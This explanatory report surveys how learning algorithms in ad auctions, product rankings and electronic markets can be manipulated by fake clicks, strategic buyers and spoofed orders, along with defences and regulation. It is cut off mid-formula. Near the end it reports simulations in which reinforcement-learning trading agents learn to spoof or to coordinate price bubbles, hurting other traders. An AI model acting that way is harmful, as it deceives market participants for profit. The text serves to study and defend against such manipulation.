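*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), protects a learner by splitting it into levels. In each round, the algorithm picks one level at random, choosing level 1 about half the time, level 2 a quarter, level 3 an eighth, and so on. If an attacker corrupts 1,000 observations, level 1 receives about 500 of them, level 5 about 31 and level 10 about one.

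The slower levels take longer to learn but are more reliable. When a slow level has enough evidence to reject an option, every faster level drops it too. If a fast level has no options left because the attacker caused it to reject the best one, it uses a slower level's choice. The algorithm doesn't require an estimate of how much corruption to expect.

Its guarantee depends on the corruption budget C, the total amount by which an attacker can alter the observations. For two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, and leaving out constant factors, regret is at most about

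(1 + C) × (log T)² ÷ Δ.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, by Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), improved this to about

C + (log T)² ÷ Δ.

With a million rounds, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the first formula gives 1.9 million and the second about 2,900. Always choosing the worse option would lose only 100,000, so the first guarantee is worthless in this case.

Lykouris and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that is close to optimal on honest data can't avoid a loss proportional to C. Suppose, for example, that 20% of visitors would click on advertisement A and 10% on B. A rival with a budget of 100 fake clicks can raise B's apparent rate to 20% for 1,000 visitors, during which the learner can't tell the two ads apart. A learner that splits these visitors evenly between the ads loses 50 real clicks. One that always shows A loses nothing here, but would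 lose 100 if A were the worse ad and the rival had boosted it instead.

Jun and colleagues point out that these guarantees assume an attacker who must prepare each change before seeing which option the learner picks. A bot that loads a web page can see the ad before deciding whether to click, so a firm should check this assumption before relying on the guarantees.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017) developed a pricing method for markets where demand changes suddenly, but its guarantee holds only if the changes are large enough to detect. An attacker could void the guarantee by keeping each change too small to detect.

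### Product rankings with fake users

Online shops, like search engines, use clicks to decide what to show first. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) cites a report that some Amazon sellers paid companies $10,000 a month to get their products into the top positions.

In the model, a real visitor looks at the products from the top down, clicks on the first acceptable one and leaves. Some give up before reaching the end. The best ranking puts the products in order of their true click rates. Of the T visitors, up to F are fake and can behave in any way, and the shop can't tell which.

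Fake visitors can permanently mislead an ordinary UCB learner. Suppose a shop expects 10 million visitors, who look only at the top product. All real visitors would click on product A if it were on top, and half would click on product B.

1. The first 520 visitors are fake and click on nothing. UCB puts each product on top about 260 times, and both averages are zero.
2. The next 520 are also fake. They click on B whenever it is on top, and never on A.
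3. B's average is now at least 0.5, while A's score, including its bonus, is at most 0.25.
4. Only real visitors arrive from now on. About half of them click on B, so its average almost certainly never falls below 0.25, and the shop never puts A on top again.

About 1,040 fake visitors therefore make the shop lose roughly 5 million clicks. The attack succeeds because it makes A look bad as well as making B look good. With fake clicks on B alone, UCB would soon have corrected the overestimate.

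#### When the shop knows how many visitors are fake

Golrezaei and colleagues' first algorithm, Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), compares products in pairs. It places A above B for good once

A's average − A's margin ≥ B's average + B's margin,

where the margin for a product that η visitors have looked at is

√(log(2nT ÷ δ) ÷ η) + F ÷ η.

Here n is the number of products, and δ is 1 ÷ (nT), a very small number. The first term allows for chance, and the second is the most that F fake visitors could have changed the average. If FAR can't yet determine which of several products is best, it puts the one with the least data on top, so a few bad early results can't keep a product hidden.

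The next table applies this rule to a shop with two products and a million visitors, where the observed click rates stay at 30% and 15%.

| Fake visitors the shop allows for | Views each product needs before FAR decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 7,700 |
| 500 | 15,800 |
| 5,000 | 88,300 |

FAR's regret grows no faster than log T + F. But if the shop sets F too low, FAR may rank a worse product above a better one, and it has no step for undoing that decision.

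#### When the shop doesn't know

The second algorithm, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), needs no estimate of F. It borrows the idea of fast and slow levels from Lykouris and colleagues. Their algorithm would not work here because ten products have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, too many to try one by one, and because the shop can't choose which products visitors look at beyond the first.

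Each FORC level therefore keeps its own list of which products beat which, and the levels share information in both directions:

- When a slow level decides that A beats B, all faster levels add this to their lists. If a list then contradicts itself, for example because it also has B beating A, FORC discards it, along with those of all faster levels, and uses the next slower one.
- Slow levels also count data from faster levels, but at a heavily reduced weight. This speeds up their learning without exposing them to many fake clicks.

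FORC's regret grows roughly in proportion to F × log T, which is a weaker guarantee than FAR's, but it did better than FAR in simulations. Golrezaei and colleagues simulated ten products and 2 million visitors, who looked only at the top four positions. About 20,000 of the visitors were fake and tried to promote the sixth- and seventh-best products. Nearly all of the fake visitors arrived early. A version of UCB for rankings soon put those two products in the top four and left them there. FAR and FORC lost more clicks at first but eventually found the best ranking.

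In one FORC run, the fastest level still ranked the two promoted products at the top after 50,000 visitors. By 150,000, a slower level had established that the best product beat the sixth-best. This contradicted the fastest level's list, so FORC discarded it. FAR took longer because its wide margins required more data.

The simulations used smaller margins than the proofs require, with only half of F in FAR's case, so they don't directly test the versions with guarantees. The attack came early, which made the task harder for all three algorithms. But Golrezaei and colleagues suggest that real products often have closer click rates, which would let an attacker succeed with fewer fake clicks, though each wrong ranking would also do less harm.

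### Trading algorithms that are harder to spoof

Wang and colleagues tested two changes to their belief learner, a trading algorithm that uses recent orders to estimate which prices are likely to result in trades. They simulated 64 traders and one manipulator, who traded for profit with or without placing false bids.

The first change is to ignore orders at the second price level, because false bids work best just behind the best bid. When nobody was spoofing, this did not measurably reduce a learner's average profit, which stayed at 658, 655 and 649 in the three markets tested. Ignoring the best bids and asks reduced profits by 1.2% to 1.5%. When a spoofer was active, ignoring the second level almost eliminated the rise in price.

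A spoofer could respond by moving the false bids one level deeper. Against ordinary learners, this cut the extra profit from spoofing by about three-quarters, and the remainder was statistically significant in only one of the three markets. Wang and colleagues don't report this test against learners that ignore the second level.

The second change corrects the learner's bids and asks. The original learner doesn't account for later chances to trade, so it often bids too low or asks too much. The corrected version adds a random amount to each bid, such as 0 to 20 ticks, and subtracts a similar amount from each ask. It trades more often and earns more.

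Wang and colleagues then let traders choose their strategies, as in their earlier tests. The table shows the highest total gains in any stable mixture of strategies they found, rounded to the nearest ten. The steady market had small shocks to the security's value and poor private estimates of it, while the volatile market had large shocks and good estimates.

| Learners available | Steady, no spoofing | Steady, spoofing | Volatile, no spoofing | Volatile, spoofing |
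|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 42,100 | 41,690 | 41,780 | 41,550 |
| Original, or ignoring a level | 42,100 | 42,120 | 41,780 | 41,780 |
| Original, or correcting bids | 42,600 | 42,570 | 42,200 | 41,840 |
| Ignoring a level, correcting bids, or both | 42,600 | 42,600 | 41,970 | 41,880 |

Ignoring a level removed the loss from spoofing in both markets. Correcting bids raised total gains but left traders in the volatile market vulnerable to spoofing. When traders had all the options, their gains were similar with and without spoofing, but in the volatile market without spoofing they did worse than when they could only correct their bids.

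These are the best of the possible outcomes. In the steady market with spoofing, one stable outcome had every trader using the original learner even though the safer one was available, and total gains were only about 41,350. A firm can't assume the rest of the market will adopt the safer rule.

### What to check before relying on a guarantee

A guarantee is only useful if the attacker's budget of false signals is small compared with the amount of honest data. A firm can estimate this budget by dividing what an attacker would gain by what each false signal costs. If a top ranking is worth $10,000 a month and a fake click costs one cent, a shop that ranks products by clicks should prepare for up to a million fake clicks a month. If it ranks by purchases instead, and each fake purchase costs $5, the figure falls to 2,000.

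The constants in a regret bound also matter. Golrezaei and colleagues prove an upper bound on FAR's regret of F + 1, plus at least 8F for each pair of products. With the 45 pairs and about 20,000 fake visitors in their simulation, the bound is more than 7 million lost clicks. FAR did well in that simulation, but the bound did not guarantee it, because only 2 million people visited and each could click at most once.

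The firm must also check what counts as one participant. F is the number of fake visits, not the number of attackers, so one person with 1,000 accounts can add 1,000 to it. Counting only one review per payment card might reduce that to a few, but only if cards are harder to get than accounts.

Finally, the firm should measure how much the rule slows learning when nobody attacks, by testing it on past data that the firm has checked. In the two-product example, a shop that allows for 500 fake visitors needs three times as much data as one that allows for none, even if no fakes ever arrive. The test data should include a period when demand really changed. FAR's guarantee applies only when each product's true click rate stays the same, so it could keep ranking an old favourite first long after customers have lost interest.

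## Learning from a counterpart who plans ahead

Robust learning rules need most of their data to come from honest sources, but some learners get all their data from one counterpart. For example, a seller with a single large buyer can learn what that buyer will pay only from how it responds to the seller's prices. The buyer may refuse a price it is willing to pay so that the seller will charge less later. That refusal is a false signal, but the seller can't filter it out as fake data, because the buyer did refuse and the sale was lost.

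### Signal-jamming

Economists studied this problem long before firms automated their pricing. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) considers a firm that has just entered a market and doesn't know how profitable it will be there. The entrant uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The established firm lowers that profit to distort the entrant's estimate.

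Suppose the established firm gives its customers private discounts, so the entrant sees only its own result:

monthly profit = true prospects − effect of the discounts + luck.

The entrant would earn $10,000 a month without the discounts, which reduce that by $4,000. If it doesn't know about the discounts, it sees only about $6,000 a month, and may conclude that the market is too small and leave.

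An entrant that expects the discounts will add the $4,000 back and reach the right estimate, but the established firm still has to keep discounting. If it stopped, the entrant would see $10,000, add $4,000 and estimate its prospects at $14,000, making it more likely to stay than if it knew the truth. Both firms therefore lose money on the discounts, even though neither is fooled on average.

This correction works only if the entrant can predict the size of the discounts. Fudenberg and Tirole assume that everyone knows the established firm's characteristics. An entrant that doesn't know how cheaply the established firm can discount has the same difficulty as the decision-maker in Frankel and Kartik's model. People in that model differ in their ability to game, so the decision-maker can't subtract the effect of gaming.

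A firm may also want its profits to look low, to keep rivals from entering its market. In a model by Rasmusen (1997), the possibility of such manipulation can make firms either more or less willing to open a new market.

### A buyer who refuses a good price

The same incentive exists when a seller learns what price to charge from a repeat buyer's choices. Suppose the buyer values an item at $10, and the seller has one to sell in each of 1,000 rounds. The seller tries $9 for 100 rounds and $5 for another 100. For the last 800 rounds, the seller charges whichever price earned more.

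| | Buyer accepts both prices | Buyer refuses $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's profit | $1,400 | $4,500 |
| Seller's revenue | $8,600 | $4,500 |
| Seller's regret, given the buyer's answers | $400 | $500 |
| Seller's regret, compared with an honest buyer | $400 | $4,500 |

Refusing $9 costs the buyer $100 during the trial and earns it an extra $4 in each of the last 800 rounds. The seller could easily miss this, because its ordinary regret hardly changes. The best fixed price against a buyer who always refuses $9 is $5, so the seller seems to have learned well. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) therefore proposes strategic regret, the measure in the last row. It compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who accepted every price below its true value.

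The buyer doesn't need to refuse every offer of $9. The trial at $5 brings in $500, so the buyer can accept 55 offers at $9, which bring in only $495, and refuse the other 45. Its profit rises to $4,555, and its answers look like those of an honest buyer whose needs vary from day to day.

Amin and colleagues had online advertising in mind. When only one advertiser bids for an ad space, the price depends entirely on the seller's reserve, the minimum it will accept. They note that this happens in a nontrivial fraction of auctions, and that the same advertiser may want thousands of ad spaces a day. They also cite evidence that bidders in search advertising behave strategically and thereby reduce the seller's revenue.

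### Why impatience helps the seller

A seller could run a longer trial so that the buyer loses more money by lying. But with these prices, a fully patient buyer will be honest only if the seller tries each price for at least 474 rounds, which leaves the seller 52 rounds to use what it has learned.

Amin and colleagues proved that no pricing algorithm avoids this problem. A buyer who would pay $10 can always copy the answers of one who would pay only $5 and get the same prices. To make honesty worthwhile, the seller must leave the $10 buyer at least as much profit as copying would bring. Against a fully patient buyer, the seller does no better than it would by repeating a one-off sale and ignoring everything it had seen.

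Their bound depends on the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights that the buyer gives to all the rounds. If each round matters 1% less to the buyer than the one before, the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, and add up to about 100. For any algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least

highest possible price × horizon ÷ 12.

With 1,000 rounds, a top price of $10 and a fully patient buyer, that is about $830.

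An impatient buyer has less reason to lie, because lying costs it money now and benefits it only later. In the example, the cheapest lie is to refuse the last 45 offers of $9.

| How much less each round matters than the last | Cost of the lie | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $45 | $3,200 |
| 1% | $21 | $54 |
| 2% | $10 | $4 |

Advertisers are often impatient. Amin and colleagues cite a film studio, for which an ad is almost worthless long after the release, and a shop that wants to reach people who have just looked at its products.

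They offer two algorithms for this case. The first suits a buyer whose value never changes. It starts at the highest plausible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. Suppose there are a million rounds, the price starts at $20 and each refusal lowers it by 0.1%. If each round matters 2% less to the buyer than the one before, a buyer who values the item at $10 starts accepting at about $9.52, because another one-cent cut isn't worth missing a purchase. A fully patient buyer would refuse about 7,600 times and then pay one cent for each remaining item.

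The second algorithm allows the buyer's value to vary. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase it tests every price for a set number of rounds, then charges the best one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie after the test, since those answers don't affect any later price. The tests are longer than the statistics alone would require, so that a buyer who lies has to give up many good purchases.

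These guarantees assume that the buyer knows the algorithm and plays perfectly against it. Keeping the algorithm secret might protect a seller for a while, but a buyer can learn a lot about it by refusing a few offers and watching the next prices.

### Limiting a bidder's effect on its own price

When several bidders compete, the seller can also set each bidder's reserve from the others' bids. If ten advertisers bid for similar ad spaces, the first one's reserve would depend only on the other nine's bids, so bidding low would not reduce it. The first advertiser's low bids would instead help its rivals by lowering their reserves.

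A related approach is to pool data from many bidders, so that each has little influence. If a bidder supplies one in 1,000 of the bids behind an average, lowering its bids by $4 moves that average by 0.4 cents. Adding a little random noise to the result, or updating it rarely, further reduces the bidder's influence.

Neither approach helps when there is only one bidder, which is when the reserve matters most. Both also assume that the other bids are informative and independent, but a shoe shop's bids reveal little about what an ad is worth to an airline, and one firm with ten accounts could control all ten bids.

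Buyers can also improve their strategies. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) shows how strategic bidders can take advantage of a seller's attempts to improve its reserve prices. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) gives simple bidding strategies for several buyers facing a seller that first explores and then exploits. Buyers can adapt these strategies to how much they know about the auction, so keeping some details secret may not be enough to protect the seller.

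### Sellers who exploit a learning buyer

A learning buyer can also be exploited. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies "mean-based" learners, which nearly always choose the action with the highest total reward so far. Many standard low-regret algorithms work this way, including EXP3 and multiplicative weights. This matters in practice because an earlier study found that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with low-regret learning.

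Suppose an item is worth $1 to the buyer in half of all rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in the remaining quarter. A seller that always charges the same price can earn at most $1 a round on average, or $1,200 over 1,200 rounds. Instead, the seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges $4 for the rest.

The buyer learns separately for each value by comparing its total gain from buying with the zero it would have gained from not buying.

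- When the item is worth $4, buying never loses money, so the buyer always buys.
- When it is worth $2, each free item gained the buyer $2 and each paid one loses $2. The total stays above zero until the last round, so the buyer keeps overpaying to the end.
- When it is worth $1, each paid item loses $3. The total reaches zero after 200 paid rounds, and the buyer stops.

The seller therefore sells in all of rounds 601 to 800, earning $800, and in about half of the last 400 rounds, earning another $800. Its revenue is $1,600, a third more than the best fixed price would earn. By ordinary standards the buyer has done nothing wrong. At a value of $2 it ends with zero, the same as if it had never bought anything.

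| What the seller does | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Charges the best fixed price | $1,200 |
| Lowers its minimum price over time, to a buyer who never bids above its value | $1,400 |
| Gives the item away, then charges $4 | $1,600 |
| Offers a carefully timed menu of such deals | Nearly $2,400 |

The last figure is the items' full value to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that takes the full value from several mean-based buyers at once. Banning bids above the item's value is a simple precaution, but it stops only part of the exploitation, as the second row shows.

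Braverman and colleagues admit that a buyer who keeps overpaying looks irrational, but they point out that the buyer can't know whether the high prices will last. They propose that the buyer compare its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it does when the item is worth less to it, as well as with each fixed bid. In the example, when the item is worth $2, the buyer would notice that its $1 policy stopped buying after round 800 and did better. They prove that a seller can't earn more from such a buyer than the best fixed price would bring, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. If every buyer in an auction learns this way, the seller gains nothing by departing from the best one-off auction. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) aims to design learners with this kind of protection for auctions whose rules may change every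 round.

### Swap regret and the Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question from auctions to any repeated game between a learner and a counterpart who plans ahead. The table below is adapted from one in the paper. In each cell, the first number is the planner's payoff in dollars and the second is the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
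|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Planner plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is the most the planner can earn per round if it announces its strategy in advance, possibly a random mixture, and the learner gives the best reply, breaking ties in the planner's favor. The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which costs the planner $2. With an even mixture, Right is a best reply and the planner averages zero. No other mixture does better, so the Stackelberg value is zero.

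A planner can beat that against a learner that picks the action with the highest total so far. Over 1,000 rounds, it works like this:

1. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner soon settles on Left, whose total reaches $50, while Middle's falls to −$500 and Right's stays at zero.
2. The planner switches to Bottom. Left loses $1 a round, so after 50 rounds its total is back to zero.
3. The learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn it $1 a round, but Middle's total is still far below zero and recovers only at the very end.
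4. The planner earns $2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or $900 in all.

The learner ends with a total of zero. No single action would have earned it more over the whole game, so its ordinary regret is also zero. Swap regret exposes the problem. It is the most the learner could have gained by following a rule of the form "whenever I played this action, I should have played that one", with a separate replacement for each action:

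swap regret = maximum over π of Σ (reward of π(action played) − reward of action played).

The sum runs over all rounds, and π is the list of replacements. Here the best list replaces Right with Middle and leaves the other actions unchanged. This replacement would have earned $1 in each of 450 rounds, so the swap regret is $450. A firm can run this check on its own records if it knows or can estimate what its other actions would have earned.

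Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the planner's average payoff can't stay above the Stackelberg value. Low swap regret means that in the rounds where the learner played Right, no other action would have done much better, so Right was close to the best reply to the planner's average behaviour in those rounds. By definition, the planner can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a best reply. The same argument applies to the learner's other actions.

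Low swap regret stops a planner from profiting by changing its behaviour over time, but the planner keeps any advantage it gets from committing to a strategy. It can still get very close to the Stackelberg value against almost any low-regret learner. This is at least as much as it would earn in an ordinary equilibrium, where neither side commits first, and often more.

### Later results and objections

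Two later papers strengthen the case for low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that it is necessary as well as sufficient, because for any learner without it, there is some game in which a planner earns much more than the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) finds that, in the long run, a planner facing a low-swap-regret learner does best by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, so it gains nothing extra by planning a sequence of moves.

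*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the planner's payoff may approach the Stackelberg value very slowly, so an advertising campaign of a few thousand auctions could end before the guarantee provides much protection.

Computation is another concern. A standard method turns an ordinary low-regret algorithm into a low-swap-regret one by running a copy of it for each action. Deng and colleagues describe the conversion as efficient, and it should be for a firm with ten possible prices. A firm with 10,000 possible prices would need 10,000 copies. Each copy would learn mainly from the rounds in which its own price was likely, so the lack of data could be a bigger problem than the computation.

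The basic guarantee also doesn't cover a learner with private information that changes from round to round, such as what an item is worth to it today. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that such games require stronger conditions than low swap regret. In the auction example, the buyer chose only between buying and not buying, and Deng and colleagues prove that any low-regret learner with only two actions has low swap regret. The buyer still lost money because the seller exploited its separate records for each value, which ordinary swap regret doesn't compare. Clicks differ in value to an ad bidder, so it needs the kind of learner that Braverman and colleagues propose.

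Finally, a firm may not want to use a low-swap-regret learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that when both sides use one, either side can guarantee its Stackelberg value by giving up learning and committing to a strategy. In some games, that is more than it would earn by learning. This argument works best for a firm that knows its counterpart's payoffs, since without them it can't easily work out which strategy to commit to.

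Deng and colleagues could not say how to compute an attacker's best plan against a mean-based learner, or whether it can always be computed. But an attacker hardly needs the best plan, since the profitable ones in this section are only two steps long.

### AI speculators and trend followers

Traders who buy because a price is rising are also learning from other people's genuine behaviour. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $102. A few large speculators buy heavily and push the price to $106. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $110. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to $102. If the speculators bought at an average of $103 and sold at $107, they make $4 a share, mostly at the trend followers' expense.

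The speculators placed only real orders, unlike the market-making algorithm that can learn to spoof by placing orders it means to cancel. Faking a signal with completed trades is usually expensive, but here the learners' reaction to the trades repays the speculators' costs.

The idea predates AI. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify the effect of trend followers, and derives a similar result for learning agents on an automated exchange. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji add evidence that several algorithms can discover the strategy together without communicating.

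*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why this is harder than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far above the true value, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others, so the plan may collapse just when it should pay off. If one speculator breaks the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing it.

The researchers simulated a market with trend followers, arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct the price, and speculators who knew about changes in the asset's value. The speculators were reinforcement-learning algorithms. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that each algorithm keeps a table of the expected payoff of every action in every situation and updates it after each trade. A simple version only reacts to past outcomes, while the planning version also accounts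 for how its trades will change the situations it faces later.

The planning algorithms learned to buy together after good news, inflate the price, and then sell together. They kept to the plan by following rules triggered when the price crossed certain thresholds. The simple version didn't produce this pattern. When trend following was strong, the planning algorithms settled on strategies that created bubbles, or the reverse when prices fell, and made the market much more fragile.

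Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know it is in a laboratory. The algorithm may behave the same way in a real market, but that market has more kinds of trader and changes while the algorithms are learning. Trend followers who keep losing money may also leave or change their rules, and the strategy depends on having many of them. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check whether trend followers do this in practice.

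Before deploying a trend-following algorithm, a firm can still test it against an opponent that plans ahead. The firm can also limit how much the algorithm buys once the price has risen well above an independent estimate of the asset's value. In the example, a trader who refused to pay more than 3% above an estimate of $102 would have stopped buying at about $105, before the speculators began to sell.

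## Changing market rules so that false signals cost more

A trader who learns to ignore suspicious orders mainly protects itself, and other traders may not do the same. An exchange, an advertising platform or a regulator can change what every participant sees, pays and risks. But honest participants must follow the same rules, so a rule is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

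### Hiding part of the order book

False orders work best just behind the best price, so Wang and colleagues tested "cloaking", in which the exchange hides the best K price levels on each side of the book. Suppose buyers are bidding 100, 98 and 95. With K = 1, traders see only the bids at 98 and 95, though the exchange still publishes every trade immediately. A spoofer that would have placed false bids at 99 can't see the bid at 100, so it places them at 97, where they have less effect. It also can't see how many orders are ahead of its own, which makes it harder to cancel the false bids before they trade.

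The researchers simulated 64 traders and one manipulator, who could choose whether to spoof. Cloaking made spoofing less common in most settings and stopped it in some. In markets where the security's true value was fairly stable, traders did better with one or two hidden levels than with a fully visible book and a possible spoofer. In the most volatile market, hiding even one level did more harm than good, because many hidden orders were out of date by the time they became visible. Hiding four levels could lead many traders to stop learning from the book.

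A spoofer can try to find the hidden bid by placing a one-unit bid above the best visible bid. In the example, a probe at 99 doesn't reveal the hidden bid, but a probe at 101 pushes the bid at 100 into view. The spoofer can then place its false bids at 99 and cancel the probe. In the simulations, probing was usually worthwhile only with several attempts at every time step. Small price steps needed more attempts, and large ones led to unwanted purchases. Profits also varied erratically with the settings, so a spoofer would struggle to find a reliable method.

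This evidence comes entirely from simulations. An exchange could start by hiding one level of the order book for a few stable shares and comparing them with similar shares whose books remain fully visible.

### Trading in batches

An exchange can also make false orders harder to cancel in time. In a frequent call market, it collects orders for a short interval, then matches them all at once, and traders see no updates in between. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, simulated the same spoofer in continuous and batch markets. These are the results for 200 traders and a volatile asset:

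| Market | Spoofer's gain | False units that traded | Other traders' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 6,664 | 3 | 6,049 |
| Batches at fixed intervals | −20,796 | 1,457 | 6,739 |
| Batches at random intervals | −22,267 | 1,667 | 6,874 |

In the batch markets, the false bids went out of date before the spoofer could replace them, and other traders sold to the spoofer at bad prices. When traders could choose their strategies, none spoofed in the larger batch markets, compared with 18% to 29% in continuous ones.

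The spoofer used a method designed for continuous trading, so these losses probably overstate the protection from batching. A spoofer designed for batches could place smaller orders or cancel just before a fixed closing time, which is a good reason to make closing times random. The drawback of batching is that honest traders have to wait briefly before each trade.

### Charging for cancellations

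Suppose a spoofer gains $50 by placing and cancelling false orders for 200 units. A fee of $0.25 per cancelled unit would remove the profit, but a market maker that cancels 19 units for each one filled would pay $4.75 per filled unit. If the market maker earns $0.10 per filled unit, it can afford a fee of only about half a cent per cancelled unit, which would cost the spoofer about $1.

Some exchanges instead charge only traders who send very many orders for each trade they make. In April 2012 the Italian stock exchange introduced a fee of one euro cent for each order beyond 100 per trade in a day, rising to 2.5 cents for the most extreme ratios and capped at €1,000 a day for each firm. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares elsewhere in Europe. After the fee, the number of shares on offer fell by about 20%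 at the best prices and by about 30% across the best five levels. Trades also moved prices about 45% more, which suggests that many of the lost orders had been genuine. The gap between the best bid and ask did not change significantly. Studies of the Italian fee disagree about whether it caused this harm.

Oslo's exchange introduced a similar fee that September, but exempted orders that stayed in the book for more than a second and changes that improved an order's price or size. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders sent fewer orders per trade and that market quality did not decline. They attribute the lack of harm to the exemptions and contrast it with Canada, where the gap between bid and ask widened by 9% after a charge on all orders and trades.

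In India, by contrast, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas found in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?* that a fee on all orders improved the market, while a fee on only some orders had little effect. The details of a fee clearly matter, but these findings conflict on which are best.

The Italian and Norwegian studies did not measure whether spoofing fell. A fee of this kind could easily miss a spoofer who places one huge false order and one small genuine one, because that is only two orders for one trade. Oslo's exemption would also cover any false order that rests for more than a second. In simulations by Nandi and colleagues, a limit on the ratio of orders and cancellations to trades caught 76% of manipulative sessions, but it also flagged 22% of an honest market maker's sessions.

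Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, suggest fees that rise with a trader's cancellation ratio. The traders in their simulation don't affect prices, so the study can't show whether such fees would work. Critics cited by Wang and colleagues warn that cancellation fees could drive away market makers and slow a market's recovery from a crash.

### Paying only for events that are expensive to fake

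If an advertiser pays for sales instead of clicks, a dishonest website owner has to buy the product to earn the commission. Faking a sale is unprofitable if

commission < price paid − what the fake buyer can recover.

Suppose a product costs $200 and a fake buyer can resell it for $160. With a $50 commission, each fake sale would make a $10 profit, but with a $30 commission it would lose $10. The advertiser should also wait until the return deadline has passed before paying the commission, since a refund would let the buyer recover the full $200.

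Honest websites then wait longer for their money and earn nothing from people who see an ad but buy elsewhere. They also have to trust the advertiser's sales count, unless a third party checks it. And a website can still claim credit for customers who would have bought anyway.

Accepting reviews only from buyers deters fake reviews by rivals more than fake reviews by sellers. A rival must spend $20 to post a bad review of a $20 product, but a seller who buys its own product gets most of the money back. If the platform takes 15% and postage costs $4, a fake good review costs the seller $7. A platform should therefore also check whether buyers have links to the seller. The buyers-only rule also excludes honest customers who bought the product elsewhere.

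For electricity, the baseline needs to be expensive to inflate. Recall the site that spent $2,000 inflating its five-day baseline and recovered the money in five paid days, at $400 a day. With a 30-day baseline, the same inflation would cost $12,000 and take 30 paid days to recover. In general, if the operator pays the same price for cuts as the customer pays for electricity,

paid days needed to break even = days used to set the baseline.

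The operator can remove the profit by measuring the baseline again before that point. Linde's plant averaged 6.5 days of high use followed by 41 days of lower use, which is far longer than this rule would allow. A customer with its own generator needs a stricter limit, because it saves fuel when it turns the generator down to inflate its purchases. The rule burdens honest customers, who must regularly return to normal use and forgo payment while the operator measures it.

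Two other designs avoid measuring a customer's past use:

- The customer buys its baseline in advance. If the site buys 1.5 MW for tomorrow and uses 1.0 MW, it sells back the other 0.5 MW. At an unchanged price it gains nothing by buying too much. The customer has to predict its own use and bears the loss if prices fall.
- The operator compares customers with a random group whom it didn't ask to cut. One household can hardly affect that group's average. This works for thousands of similar homes but not for a paper mill with no close equivalent.

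### Laws against spoofing

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act banned spoofing in US futures markets. It defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel an order before anyone can trade against it. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, focuses more on an order's effects. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A trader has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed a practice the regulator accepts.

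In 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay a record $920 million over manipulation in precious metals and US Treasury markets. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that this was one of 16 spoofing cases the CFTC filed and resolved that year.

More recent enforcement has had mixed results, and not all of it concerns spoofing. The Mango Markets convictions collapsed, while FERC issued an order against American Efficient in 2026. In July 2025, India's securities regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating index options and impounded about $570 million. The firm disputes the accusation.

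### When an algorithm learns to manipulate

Under US law, spoofing requires intent, and recklessness is not enough. Byrd points out that a trading algorithm that learns to spoof without its owner's knowledge may therefore not break any rule. The owner's legal position is presumably weaker if they keep running the algorithm after someone notices the behaviour.

In a simulated market, Byrd tested how easily learning agents rewarded only for profit would begin to spoof. An agent that could only buy and sell earned about $400 a day. An agent that could also place bids below the market price and cancel them learned to spoof and earned about $62,000 a day, mostly at the expense of traders who read the order book.

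Byrd then trained the agent with a spoofing detector, which scores a sequence of actions from 0 to 1. In one version,

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score),

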